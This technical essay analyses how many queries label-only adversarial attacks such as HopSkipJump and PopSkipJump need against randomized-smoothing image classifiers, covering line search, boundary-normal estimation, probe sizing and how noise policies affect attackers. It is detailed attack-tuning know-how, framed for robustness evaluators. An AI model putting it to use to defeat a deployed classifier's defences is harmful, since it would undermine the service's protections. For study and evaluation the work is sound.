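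The stopping rule ends the search at about the point where one more query would save less than one probe in the next stage. Probes centred far from the boundary carry little information, so an error in the search means that the next stage needs more of them. Early search queries save many probes each, and later ones save fewer. When the band is much wider than a fixed tolerance such as HopSkipJump's d^(−3/2), searching to that tolerance would give precision that the attack cannot use.

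In later rounds, the search interval extends 50% beyond the current misclassified point, because that point tends to be very close to the boundary and the curve is easier to fit from both sides. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried starting each search from a narrower range around the previous round's centre and slope. On 20 images, this reduced search queries without significantly affecting the final perturbations.

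This search takes more computation than bisection. On the CIFAR-10 grid, choosing one query involves about 5.6 million terms (author's calculation), and the attack must wait for each answer before choosing the next query. But the search uses only a small share of the label queries. At the highest noise levels in the 2021 experiments, estimating the normal took at least 100 times as many queries as the search.

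The published grid does not suit every smoothed classifier. Its slopes run from 10 to 1,000 per length of the search interval, so w ranges from 4% down to 0.04% of that length. With the image 0.32 from the boundary and an interval of about 0.48, w is 6.5% of the interval at n = 100 and about half of it at n = 1 (author's calculation, for σ = 0.25). Both values exceed the grid's maximum, so the estimated band would be too narrow and the confidence in its centre too high. An evaluator should add gentler slopes to the grid before using the method in such a case.

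### Testing the sigmoid assumption

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues support the sigmoid with plots of output probabilities along the search lines for one MNIST image and one CIFAR-10 image at several stages of an attack. The curves were S-shaped, and those for CIFAR-10 were close to a sudden step. They report similar plots for almost all the images they checked. But the plots show the probabilities an ordinary network assigns to its classes, not how often a smoothed classifier returns each label. The evidence for smoothing is less direct. PopSkipJump found perturbations of about the same size when the classifier added Gaussian noise to each input as under other kinds of randomness.

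For a flat boundary, the sigmoid differs from the normal curve by up to two percentage points, which makes little difference to a search that uses a few dozen labels. Detecting this gap would take about 500 repeats even at the most favourable position (author's calculation, for a gap of two standard errors). The gap can be larger if the boundary is curved, there is a third class, or the line crosses the boundary more than once. With multiple crossings, the probability is not monotonic, so the guarantees of Karp and Kleinberg's model do not apply either.

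An evaluator can test the curve after the search by repeating the fit used earlier to measure the band's width, with fresh queries at more positions. If kⱼ of the m answers at position j are the original class, and the fitted curve predicts a probability pⱼ there, the test statistic is

X² = Σ (kⱼ − mpⱼ)² / (mpⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

This adds up the squared gaps between observed and predicted counts relative to their expected size.

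With seven positions and two fitted values (centre and slope), X² exceeds 11.1 only about 5% of the time if the curve is right and the answers are independent. A larger value is a reason to examine the line more closely. Some positions should be well outside the band, because a second crossing may lie outside the fitted region. Where possible, each position should still have at least a few expected answers of each kind. A coarse scan of the whole line, with one label per position, can check for a second crossing using few queries.

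### How many labels a known band requires

If the evaluator knows the shape and width of the band, they only need to find where the crossing is. The number of labels this takes follows from a short calculation by the author, which assumes a flat boundary, two classes and independent noise.

Let z be the crossing's distance from the image along a line perpendicular to the boundary. The probability of the original class at distance x is p(x) = Φ((z − x)/w). One label at x contributes *Fisher information* about z, a measure of how precisely the label can fix z, equal to

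I(x) = p′(x)² / [ p(x)(1 − p(x)) ]

where p′ is the slope of p. At the crossing, p = ½ and the slope has size 1/(w√(2π)), so I(z) = 2/(πw²). The standard error after m labels near the crossing is 1/√(mI), which gives

m = (π/2) × (w / standard error)²

For a standard error of 0.01 at σ = 0.25:

| Votes per label, n | Half-width of band, w | Labels, m | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | about 980 | about 980 |
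| 25 | 0.063 | about 62 | about 1,540 |
| 100 | 0.031 | about 15 | about 1,540 |

The formula describes the limit of many labels, so it is less exact at 15 labels than at 980. It also assumes that the attacker has already reached the band. A label at distance w from the crossing carries 69% as much information as one at the crossing, a label at 2w carries 21%, and a label at 3w carries 2%. Reaching the band takes few halvings. On a line of length 10, about eight shrink the interval to roughly w at n = 100, and five are enough at n = 1.

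When the shape is known, placing the crossing within 0.25w with 95% confidence takes about 95 labels inside the band. Majority voting, which assumes the worst case, took about 1,600 labels on the line with 1,024 positions for the same tolerance (ε = 0.1 in Karp and Kleinberg's model). The count of 95 can be below the information limit of 345 because that limit holds only when answers are 60% reliable at every position.

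The band is wider along a line at an angle θ to the boundary normal, so reaching the same standard error along the line takes 1/cos² θ times as many labels, or four times as many at 60 degrees. For a given number of labels, the precision in perpendicular distance to the boundary does not depend on θ.

### Why more votes help the attacker

The defender takes more votes to give ordinary users more reliable labels, but these votes also average out noise for the attacker without extra queries. In the table, the number of labels the attacker needs falls from 980 to 15, while the number of votes the defender must take rises from 980 to about 1,540.

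The total number of votes goes up because a majority label leaves out the margin. The label is the same whether the winning class gets 51 votes out of 100 or 90. Near the crossing, this loses about 36% of the information in the votes, so for large n the search uses π/2 ≈ 1.57 times as many votes as it would with one vote per label. If the service charges in proportion to computing time, the search at n = 100 could cost more even though it takes far fewer queries.

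Lowering n, the number of noise samples the classifier draws per query, would force the attacker to send more queries, but it would also make answers worse for everyone else. With a very large n, the search needs almost as few queries as it would against a deterministic classifier.

### A lower bound from uncertainty about the boundary

The counts so far apply to particular methods or to a search along one line. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study the minimum number of queries any attack needs. Their attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task, the data distribution and the training method, but not the training data or any random choices during training. After q yes/no queries, the attacker must give a rule that perturbs every input by at most a fixed distance. The attack succeeds if this rule causes at least half as many errors as the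 best possible rule for that classifier.

Let a be the largest probability that any single rule, fixed in advance, succeeds against a randomly trained classifier. If the attacker may fail with probability η, Głuch and Urbanke prove that

q ≥ log₂( (1 − η)/a )

The proof models the attack as a tree in which each query splits a branch in two and each final branch ends in one perturbation rule. With q queries, the tree has at most 2^q final branches. Each rule works with probability at most a, so the attack succeeds with probability at most 2^q × a. For example, if no fixed rule works on more than one classifier in a million, an attack that succeeds 99% of the time needs at least 20 queries (author's calculation).

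The bound is high when training can lead to many different boundaries that require different perturbations, which Głuch and Urbanke call high entropy. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, on data from two parallel line segments, an attack that comes close enough to the maximum damage needs a number of queries proportional to the number of training examples. A straight-line classifier on the same data would take only a constant number, because two binary searches can find the line. For a network with quadratic activations on data from two concentric spheres, Głuch and Urbanke prove a bound proportional to the dimension d, but only for a simplified model of the network's errors. The versions closer to the real network depend on a conjecture.

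One of their results concerns a defence based on smoothing and random partitions of the input space. It guarantees a number of queries of at least order

(distance between the classes) / (√d × allowed perturbation)

while at most doubling the error rate. The factor √d makes this weak for images. With d = 150,528, a guarantee of order 100 queries covers only perturbations shorter than about 1/39,000 of the distance between the classes, up to an unknown constant (author's calculation). The defence also differs from Cohen and colleagues' classifier, so the guarantee does not carry over.

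Głuch and Urbanke assume that repeated queries get the same answer. Their basic bound still holds when answers are noisy, because a noisy yes/no answer still creates only two branches (author's argument). But the bound counts every answer as a full bit of information, whereas an answer that is right 60% of the time carries at most 0.029 bits. A bound that accounted for this could be up to about 34 times higher if all answers were that unreliable. Smoothed classifiers give nearly noise-free answers outside the band, so the increase would depend on how many of the attacker's queries must fall inside the band.

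For a smoothed image network, finding a is the harder problem and would require knowing how much the boundary varies across networks from the same training process. The theorem also concerns an attack on the whole data distribution, and an attacker who only needs to change one image's label may need far fewer queries. Głuch and Urbanke leave open whether a general defence could force the number of queries to grow exponentially with d.

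## Estimating which way the boundary faces

Once the line search has found a point near the smoothed boundary, the attacker needs the boundary normal there to choose the next step. Estimating the normal takes many more label queries than the line search because the normal is a direction in d dimensions, whereas the search finds only a position on a line, and each label gives at most one bit about the normal.

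### The label-weighted sum

As in HopSkipJump, the attacker estimates the normal from B random probes u₁, …, u_B and their labels. The estimate is the direction of

v = y₁u₁ + y₂u₂ + … + y_B u_B

where yᵢ is +1 if probe i is misclassified and −1 if not. HopSkipJump's probes all have the same length δ, the probe radius. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use Gaussian vectors, which have almost the same length in high dimensions. If β is the standard deviation of each entry, that length is about β√d.

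At a flat boundary, a probe's label depends only on its movement along the normal, which also has standard deviation β. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, this movement is typically about 1/55 of the probe's length.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the two parts of each probe add up. Measured in units of β, the parts along the boundary are unrelated to the labels, so they sum to a random vector of length about √(B(d − 1)). The parts along the normal sum to about Bα, where α is the average product of a probe's label and its normal component. The expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true normal is therefore

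E[cos] ≈ 1 / √(1 + (d − 1)/(Bα²))

Solving for B gives the number of probes needed for a target cosine C:

B ≈ C²/(1 − C²) × (d − 1)/α²

Without noise, α is the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable, √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Reaching a cosine of 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 image then takes B ≈ (0.04/0.96) × 3,071/0.637 ≈ 200 probes. An ImageNet image needs about 9,850 for the same cosine, because B grows in proportion to d (author's calculations).

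An estimate with a cosine of 0.2, which corresponds to an angle of 78 degrees, can still be useful. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.02, and the estimate's error is spread thinly over thousands of directions along the boundary. HopSkipJump starts with even lower cosines, about 0.14 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on ImageNet from its first 100 probes. *QEBA* (2020), a label-only attack that draws its probes from a smaller set of directions, gives the same value of 0.02 for ImageNet. Its formula, c√(B/d) with c between 2/π and 1, agrees with the one above when B is much smaller than d.

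*Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (Plan and Vershynin, 2012) studies how to recover an unknown direction from random measurements that each return only a sign. If nothing is known about the direction, their estimator reduces to the same normalized sum v, and their error bound implies a number of measurements proportional to d/α². The estimator does not require knowing how the probability of each sign depends on the measurement, as long as α is positive. An attacker can therefore compute v without knowing the width of the noisy band, and needs the width only to decide how many probes to send. The theorem assumes Gaussian probes and independent answers. Plan and Vershynin note that if every entry of the probes is +1 or −1, accurate recovery can be impossible even without noise.

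### How noise multiplies the number of probes

Noise enters the formula only through α. The number of probes needed to reach a given cosine is proportional to 1/α², so noise multiplies the noise-free count.

If each label is flipped with probability ε, regardless of the probe, α is multiplied by 1 − 2ε and the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes. A 10% flip rate requires 1.56 times as many, which raises the CIFAR-10 count from about 200 to 314. A 25% rate requires 4 times as many, and a 40% rate 25 times as many.

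The 2021 MNIST test with randomly replaced labels gives a rough check. PopSkipJump's median total rose from 14,270 queries without noise to 17,931 with 10% of labels replaced, an increase of 26%. This is less than the 56% predicted for a 10% flip rate because many replacements are not flips. With ten classes, randomly replacing a wrong label restores the original class only one time in nine. The average flip rate near the boundary is therefore about 5.6%, which predicts an increase of 27% (author's calculation). With 5% of labels replaced, the total was 17,856, an increase of 25%, but the same calculation predicts only 12%. This may be because the attack's grid contains only two error rates.

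**A noisy band.** Near a flat smoothed boundary, the probability of each label follows a normal curve with half-width w. The labels behave as if the defender moved each probe a further random distance along the normal, with standard deviation w, and then returned an exact label. The attacker knows only its own part of the total movement, so α shrinks by a factor of β/√(β² + w²). The multiplier is

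1 + (w/β)²

This is the author's derivation, for two classes and independent noise. For a CIFAR-10 image and a cosine of 0.2:

| β, the probe's standard deviation along the normal | Multiplier | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| 10w | 1.01 | about 200 |
| w | 2 | about 400 |
| w/3 | 10 | about 2,000 |
| w/10 | 101 | about 20,000 |

If the labels also contain random flips, the two multipliers apply together.

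A similar ratio matters when the attacker sees scores. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) analyse a defence that adds Gaussian noise once to each query. With defender noise ν and attacker probe size μ, their upper bound on the number of queries grows with (ν/μ + 0.71)², which is also approximately quadratic in ν/μ when ν is much larger than μ. They also note that taking a majority over many noisy copies, as randomized smoothing does, can help an attacker estimate gradients more accurately. In the label-only formula, more votes have this effect by reducing w.

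### Why HopSkipJump's probes are too small

HopSkipJump sets its probe radius to D/d, where D is the distance from the original image to the point where the last bisection began. Chen and colleagues derive this choice from a bound on the error that curvature causes. If S is the difference between the scores of the wrong and right classes, and its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the cosine between the expected estimate and the true normal is at least

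1 − (9/8) × (Lδd/‖∇S‖)²

The bound stays useful as d grows only if δ shrinks like 1/d. When labels are exact, tiny probes work well as long as the bisection ends close enough to the boundary.

Tiny probes fail on a smoothed classifier. For a CIFAR-10 image with D = 1, σ = 0.25 and 100 votes per label, HopSkipJump's probe radius is about 0.00033. This makes β about 0.000006, while w is 0.031, so the multiplier is about 28 million (author's calculation). The probes are so close together that they effectively repeat one query, and their labels differ because of the defender's noise, with almost no relation to the probes' directions.

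PopSkipJump therefore uses much larger probes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give the radius as √d × D/100, which makes β equal to 1% of D, but the value they list for CIFAR-10 is 0.185D, a third of what that formula gives. They ran HopSkipJump on ordinary deterministic networks with radii from D/d to D, found that the radius had little effect on the results, and picked one of the largest radii that did not change them significantly.

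In 2021 tests with labels drawn at random from the network's output probabilities, HopSkipJump with repeated queries needed several orders of magnitude more queries than PopSkipJump. Giving it PopSkipJump's larger radius greatly reduced the gap, although PopSkipJump still needed far fewer queries.

Chen and colleagues may also have increased the probe radius in 2019, when they attacked an MNIST defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input. HopSkipJump was unstable against this defence until they raised the bisection tolerance to 0.01. Their formula ties the probe radius to this tolerance. If their code followed the formula, the radius grew to 0.28D, the same as PopSkipJump's later setting for MNIST (author's calculation).

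### How curvature limits the radius

Larger probes reduce the effect of noise, but the boundary is not flat over long distances. Suppose the original class occupies a ball of radius r. A probe of length δ from a point on its surface moves mostly sideways, so it ends up about δ²/(2r) outside the ball. If this distance is large compared with both β and w, nearly every probe gets the same label, as if the probes had started away from a flat boundary.

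The table shows how many probes it takes to reach a cosine of 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 image with D = 1 and σ = 0.25. The curved boundary is a sphere of radius 10, chosen only for illustration (author's calculations).

| Probe radius | 100 votes, flat | 100 votes, curved | 1 vote, flat | 1 vote, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00033 (HopSkipJump) | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 360 billion | 360 billion |
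| 0.185 (listed by PopSkipJump) | 18,000 | 18,000 | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |
| 0.55 (√d × D/100) | 2,200 | 2,700 | 126,000 | 126,000 |
| 1.74 (β = w at 100 votes) | 400 | tens of millions | 13,000 | 18,500 |

With 100 votes, the best radius for this sphere is about 0.67, where the multiplier is about 12. With one vote, the band is wider and hides more of the curvature, so the best radius is larger, about 1.9. Even at that radius, the attacker needs about eight times as many probes as with 100 votes. Setting β = w only doubles the count at a flat boundary, but it can make β far too large at a curved one.

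No source measures the curvature of smoothed image classifiers well enough to calculate the best radius in advance, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues leave a method based on measured curvature to future work. Experiments on other classifiers show a trade-off, but they measure different outcomes. On a CIFAR-10 network with exact labels, the radius Chen and colleagues chose gave a higher average cosine than radii 10 and 100 times smaller or larger. The largest radius in that test was about a third of D (author's calculation from the default tolerance), so probes of PopSkipJump's size probably lose some accuracy when labels are exact. That loss apparently had little effect on the final perturbations in the tests by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and it is small next to a multiplier in the millions.

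Score-based attacks have a similar limit. In 2021, Qin and colleagues found on ImageNet that raising the probe size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased one attack's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8% and another's from 5.0% to 25.7%. But they found that a defence with noise of 0.01 hardly ever stopped an attack with probes of 0.01. They criticize earlier work for overestimating how well small noise defends, because it didn't let the attacker enlarge the probes.

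For smoothed classifiers, Maho and colleagues report that normals estimated with and without smoothing agree well when the probes have a larger variance than the smoothing noise. This fits the formula, since at β = σ the noise multiplier is 2 with one vote and about 1.02 with 100. With one vote, the probe and the smoothing noise add up to a single Gaussian with variance σ² + β², so the expected estimate is the gradient of the vote probability at that higher noise level (author's derivation). At β = σ, the attacker therefore estimates the normal for a classifier with 1.41 times as much noise. The error from large probes is the difference between this normal and the one at σ, and its size depends on the network.

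An evaluator can choose the radius by testing several at one point near the boundary, using the same number of probes at each. The evaluator makes two independent estimates at each radius and computes the cosine between them. A higher cosine means less random error, but both estimates could still share a bias from the boundary's shape, so the evaluator should also check that steps along the estimate shorten the perturbation.

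### Starting away from the boundary

If the probes start at a distance Δ from a flat boundary, more of them get the same label and α falls. Including the noisy band, the number of probes is multiplied by a further

exp( Δ²/(β² + w²) )

Chen and colleagues reduce this cost by subtracting the average label from every yᵢ before computing the sum. If 95 of 100 labels are +1, the ordinary sum consists mostly of random vectors that all have the same sign. Subtracting the average gives the five unusual labels much more weight. The extra multipliers are (author's calculation, for many probes):

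| Distance from the boundary, in units of √(β² + w²) | Ordinary sum | Average subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 55 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 44 |

In CIFAR-10 tests, subtracting the average improved the estimate most when the probe radius was badly chosen and the labels were uneven. PopSkipJump omits this correction, but an evaluator can add it without extra queries.

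The correction can't help when every probe returns the same label, because subtracting the average then leaves a sum of zero. At three units from the boundary, 100 probes all return the same label 87% of the time. A zero sum can cause the HopSkipJump crashes that Maho and colleagues observed.

### How to split queries between search and probes

A more precise line search reduces Δ and saves probes. Suppose β is much smaller than w and the attacker uses the ordinary sum. If a perfect starting point would require N probes, the error left after m search labels inside the band adds about 1.57N/m probes. The total number of search labels and probes is lowest at m ≈ 1.25√N (author's calculation, using the search precision for a band of known shape).

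This gives about 60 search labels for 2,200 probes, or 37 probes per search label, and about 170 for 18,000 probes, or 107 per search label. The best split therefore shifts towards probes as noise increases. This is consistent with the ratio of at least 100 that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report at their highest noise levels, where an attack could need a million queries. With exact labels the ratio is much lower, about 9 to 1 for ten rounds of HopSkipJump on ImageNet.

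Probes don't depend on each other's results, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues sent them in batches of 256. The one-at-a-time search used far fewer queries than the probes but took a comparable amount of computing time in their experiments.

### Inconsistencies in PopSkipJump's formulas

An evaluator who implements the method from the paper should correct several details:

- **Two meanings of β.** In the cosine formula, β is the standard deviation of each entry of a probe. Elsewhere it is the probe radius divided by D. The listed values of 0.280 for MNIST and 0.185 for CIFAR-10 are of the second kind. Using 0.185 as a standard deviation in the example above would predict about 207 probes where the correct number is about 18,000.
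- **The conversion from radius to standard deviation.** The paper divides the radius by d. A Gaussian vector with that standard deviation would be too short by a factor of √d, so the divisor should be √d.
- **The exponent in equation 6.** For a boundary without a noisy band, the paper has α proportional to exp(−(βΔ)²/2). The scaling rule in its own appendix gives exp(−(Δ/β)²/2), which is correct. With Δ = β = 0.01, the printed version predicts almost no loss, but the attacker actually needs 2.7 times as many probes.
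- **A missing square.** The appendix states the limit of the cosine with α where the derivation and the main formula have α².

These may be errors only in the text. The released code would show which formulas the experiments used.

### How much the number of probes per round matters

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump on deterministic classifiers using one to five times its default number of probes per round. More probes made each round more effective, but the perturbation size after a given total number of queries hardly changed. They conclude that their formulas for the number of probes are not essential to PopSkipJump's efficiency.

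When the cosine C is small, C² is proportional to the number of probes. Near a flat boundary, with a step size suited to the estimate, the relative progress in one round is also proportional to C² (author's calculation, for small steps). This suggests that one round with 500 probes makes about as much progress as five rounds with 100 each, though the five rounds need extra line searches.

The experiment covered only a fivefold range and used exact labels, so it does not show that noise adds few queries. In the calculation, progress is proportional to Bα², and dividing the same probes differently among the rounds does not change α. With a noise multiplier of 89, as for the 0.185 radius with 100 votes, the attacker therefore needs about 89 times as many probes in total, however many rounds it uses.

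## Testing whether the noise is independent

The query counts for the line search and the boundary normal assume that the defender draws fresh noise for every label query. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' definition of a probabilistic classifier requires repeated queries at one input to give independent, identically distributed answers. They met this condition in their experiments by adding the randomness themselves. A real service may not meet it, since an operator can reuse noise to save computation, make results reproducible or stop attackers from averaging it out.

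The independence assumption has two parts. Repeats of the same image must get fresh draws, or the attacker gains little by repeating a query. Different images must also get unrelated draws, or the labels along a line can share the same error. A service that resets its random seed before every query violates both conditions, because every image gets the same n noise vectors (a *noise set*). A service that computes the seed from the pixels violates only the first, because repeats of one image get the same noise set but different images get unrelated ones.

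### What correlated repeats are worth

Suppose an attacker sends one image r times and records the fraction of answers that are the original class. Each answer has variance v, and each pair of answers has correlation ρ. The variance of the fraction is then

(v/r) × [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

With independent answers, it would be v/r. The r correlated answers are therefore worth only

r_eff = r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

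independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. For r = 100 and ρ = 0.05, it is 100/5.95, or about 17. A thousand repeats are worth 19.6, and no number of repeats is worth more than 1/ρ = 20.

Such a correlation can have an innocent cause. Labels near the boundary have a correlation of about 0.05 if 8 of the 100 noise vectors used for each label are the same in every query, or if the service picks one of 20 stored noise sets at random for each query (author's calculations, averaging over the possible stored vectors).

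An attacker who assumes independence underestimates the error. With 100 answers split about evenly, the assumed standard error is 5 percentage points, but the true one is 12. A 95% confidence interval based on the assumed error contains the true probability only about 58% of the time (author's calculation, using a normal approximation).

### How a search stops in the wrong place

In the earlier example with 16 intervals, noisy binary search recovered from a wrong answer at position 4 by querying that position again. If the service repeats its earlier answer for an identical image, the second query returns the same error. The search counts it as new evidence, then queries positions 3 and 4 again. After seven answers, it assigns a probability of 99.6% to the wrong interval, 3–4 (author's calculation, again assuming 95% reliability). A rule that stops at 99% would end the search there, 1.5 intervals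 short of the boundary.

PopSkipJump's search can run into the same error because it chooses positions from a fixed grid and may choose the same one twice. An evaluator can avoid exact repeats by changing one randomly chosen pixel value by one level on the 0–255 scale before each query. This works if the service computes its seed from the exact pixels, but not if it uses the same noise set for every image.

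### Four noise policies

The table compares four ways of choosing noise, assuming a flat boundary, two classes and a plain majority of n votes. The last column is for a point the attacker has placed just past the boundary it found. This comparison does not appear in any source, and the entries are the author's inferences and calculations.

| Noise policy | What repeating one image reveals | Is bisection exact? | Does the point stay misclassified with new noise? |
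|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draws for every query | The probability of each label, with growing precision | No | About half the time, on every query |
| One fixed noise set for all images | Nothing after the first answer | Yes, but for a displaced boundary | 50% of the time after a change of seed |
| Noise fixed by the image | Nothing after the first answer, unless the attacker alters the image slightly | No | About 50% of the time at the smoothed boundary, less often inside it |
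| A cycle of K noise sets | K answers, which then repeat in order | Yes, if the attacker keeps track of the cycle | K/(K + 1) of the time, if the point is past all K boundaries |

If the classifier uses the same n noise samples for every query, the returned label changes where half of the noisy copies lie on each side of the base boundary. That position depends on the median of the n noise components perpendicular to the boundary. For large n, the median has a standard deviation of σ√(π/2)/√n, which equals w, the half-width of the noisy band. Fixing the noise therefore replaces the band with a sharp boundary, typically about w from the smoothed one.

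The original HopSkipJump works against such a classifier, and the noise multiplier of 28 million no longer applies to its tiny probes. But at the displaced boundary of a real network, a single vote usually decides the label. Very small probes therefore measure the base model's boundary near one noisy copy of the input, and the direction of that boundary may differ from that of the smoothed boundary. Larger probes change more votes and average over more copies.

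A point just past the displaced boundary has an even chance of staying misclassified with a new noise set, because the new boundary is equally likely to lie on either side of the old one. To raise this chance to 95%, the point must be a further 2.3w past the boundary, or about 0.073 for σ = 0.25 and n = 100. Without that margin, the chance is probably below one half on a real network, because an attack that compares many directions tends to pick one where the original noise set happens to make the attack easier.

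**Noise fixed by the image.** Repeating an identical query gives no new information here, but an attacker can get a new noise set by changing one pixel value by one level. This moves the image by 0.004, far less than the w of 0.031 in the example, and an ImageNet image has at least 150,528 such neighbours. The probes for the boundary normal are already all different images, so this policy adds almost nothing to the largest part of the query count.

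The attacker must not be able to predict the noise. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an analyst chooses each question about a dataset based on earlier answers. With n data points, randomized methods can answer a number of questions that grows roughly as n². Deterministic methods can match this with a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, but only against an analyst with limited computing power. An analyst without that limit can make any deterministic method fail after a number of questions roughly proportional to n. These results do not cover classifiers, but by analogy, noise computed from the image and a secret key should look freshly drawn to a practical attacker who avoids exact repeats.

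If the classifier uses a short cycle of K noise sets, an attacker who is the only user knows which set comes next and can interleave K bisections, one per set. With three sets and 26 steps per bisection, 78 queries locate all three displaced boundaries. Their average lies about 0.58w from the smoothed boundary. If other users' queries also advance the cycle, each of the attacker's queries gets something closer to a random pick from the K sets, and repeating one image gives at most K independent answers.

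### Draws shared between nearby images

Some services may use one set of noise samples for all the images in a batch and draw a new set for the next batch. Labels for the same image in different batches are then independent, but labels within a batch are not. An attacker can use this dependence to tell which of two images is closer to the boundary.

Suppose two images are near the boundary, and one is 0.1w farther across it than the other. The farther image is misclassified about 4 percentage points more often. With independent draws, detecting this gap at two standard errors takes about 1,260 pairs of queries. With shared draws, the labels differ only when the displaced boundary falls between the two images. This happens in about one pair in 25, and at a flat boundary a single such pair shows which image is farther across (author's calculations). In simulation studies, using shared draws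 this way is called *common random numbers*.

Shared noise can also hurt the attacker. If all the probes in a batch share a noise set that the line search did not use, their boundary is displaced by about w, and small probes may all return the same label. The attacker can avoid this by including several positions along the line in the same batch and using the probes around the position where the label changes.

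### What Lucas and colleagues found

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that defences should avoid randomness where possible. They consider an attacker who sends the same image repeatedly until one answer is wrong. If each answer is correct with probability p and the answers are independent, the chance that all N are correct is p^N. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the "Nag Factor". A deterministic classifier does not have this weakness, because it always gives the same answer to the same image.

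To measure the effect, they ran a base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, shuffled the votes into groups of n and took the majority of each group. They compared this with *deterministic smoothing*, which resets the random seed before every prediction and so uses the same set of noise samples for every image. Deterministic smoothing's accuracy stayed constant as the number of attempts grew, and randomized smoothing's accuracy fell below it for every n tested, including n = 100.

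The comparison holds on average but not for every image. Lucas and colleagues write that p^N cannot exceed the deterministic classifier's accuracy. For a single image, however, the fixed noise set may give a wrong label, and deterministic smoothing then fails on every attempt. The experiment used ordinary test images, so it measures the effect of repetition without any search for a perturbation.

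With many votes per label, repeating a query helps the attacker only near the boundary. For σ = 0.25, n = 100 and an image 0.05 inside a flat boundary, ten attempts have about a 43% chance of producing a wrong label, and 100 almost always produce one. At a distance of 0.10, even 1,000 attempts have only about an even chance. With one vote per label, the earlier example image, 0.32 from the boundary, has a 65% chance of getting a wrong label within ten attempts (author's calculations). If the noise depends on the image, the attacker can submit near-copies instead, and a near-copy that gets a wrong label keeps getting it until the operator changes the key. The evaluator has to decide whether a single wrong label counts as a successful attack.

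Lucas and colleagues also tested attackers who know the model. The attacks used projected gradient descent, which follows the model's gradients while keeping the perturbation within a size limit. The random and fixed versions of smoothing reached the same accuracy under attack at about five votes per label. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from combining votes around the image, not from the randomness of the noise.

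The five-vote result doesn't carry over directly to label-only attacks, because an attacker with gradients doesn't need to find a boundary from noisy labels, the step where fresh noise adds the most queries. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier evidence that randomness hinders query-based attacks, and propose testing such attacks on deterministic versions of random defences.

Lucas and colleagues point out that fixing the noise also voids smoothing's certificate if the attacker knows the seed, because the attacker can choose a perturbation to suit those particular noise vectors. They therefore expected deterministic smoothing to be easier to attack and were surprised that projected gradient descent did no better against it. The attack may not have been strong enough to exploit the known noise.

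The results for two other defences were mixed. One adds noise to an image and then refines it with an energy-based model, which scores how much an image resembles the training data. Its random and fixed versions were almost equally robust. The other, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy images into clean ones. Lucas and colleagues made it cycle through different numbers of seeds. Its accuracy under attack was:

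| Seeds in the cycle | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| 3 or more | 88% |
| Original version with random noise | 88% |

Lucas and colleagues emphasize that the version with one seed keeps 76% of the original's robustness, but fixing the seed still lowered robustness by 21 percentage points. The match at three seeds suggests another explanation for part of the 88%. Each step of the attack may have used a gradient for one noise pattern, and the next step replaced that pattern with another. An attacker who averaged the gradients over all three seeds might do better (author's inference), in which case the 88% would partly reflect a weakness in the attack.

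A deterministic copy can still help an evaluator who has the model. Lucas and colleagues propose checking gradient attacks by testing a grid of points in a space of one to six directions around an image. On a deterministic defence known to hide its gradients, one run of projected gradient descent found 63% of the images that any of their searches showed to be vulnerable, twenty runs found 91%, and the grid found 95%. On an undefended model, one run found 92%. For smoothing, a similar check on a fixed-seed copy can show whether an attack fails because of noisy labels or for another reason.

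### Repeatable answers in 2026 defences

Two defences from 2026 avoid randomness that changes between queries, although neither is a form of smoothing. *ADS-C* (Ullah and Khojasteh, 2026) alters the class probabilities that a service returns, so that a competitor cannot use them to train a good copy of the model. In one variant, the service protects the top label for only a randomly chosen share of the inputs. It makes this choice once per input from a fixed seed, because an attacker could average out a choice that changed with each query.

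The drawback is what they call a "persistent error set", the inputs that always get the wrong label because the defence has changed it. At their strongest main setting, with 90% of inputs protected, the service's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell by 6.4 percentage points. Ullah and Khojasteh say that repeated queries give the attacker no more information. This is true of exact repeats, but querying near-copies could still reveal a random choice that depends on exact pixel values (author's inference).

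In randomized smoothing, averaging the labels from repeated queries recovers the ideal smoothed classifier's label, which is the answer the operator wants users to get. If the operator fixes the noise to hide this label from attackers, some ordinary users will get the same wrong answer every time they repeat a query.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) protects against attackers who see scores. It maps the true score margin to a misleading one through either a high or a low branch. If the branch is chosen at random, an attacker can undo the defense by querying the same image until both values appear, since the larger value always comes from the high branch. Fu and colleagues therefore make the deterministic version the default. They calculate that seeing both values takes five queries on average when the branches are equally likely, but the correct figure is three (author's calculation).

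In Fu and colleagues' main ImageNet test on a WideResNet, accuracy under the most effective attack was 61.3% for the random version and 60.9% for the deterministic one. None of the tested attacks submitted the same image more than once to separate the branches, so the similar results do not show that the random version is safe. The defence never changes the top label, and Fu and colleagues say it neither helps nor harms against label-only attacks.

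### Surrogates that replace voting

Bisection is also exact against the vote-predicting network of Park and colleagues, but it finds that network's own boundary. How close that boundary is to the smoothed classifier's depends on how well the network has learned the vote probabilities.

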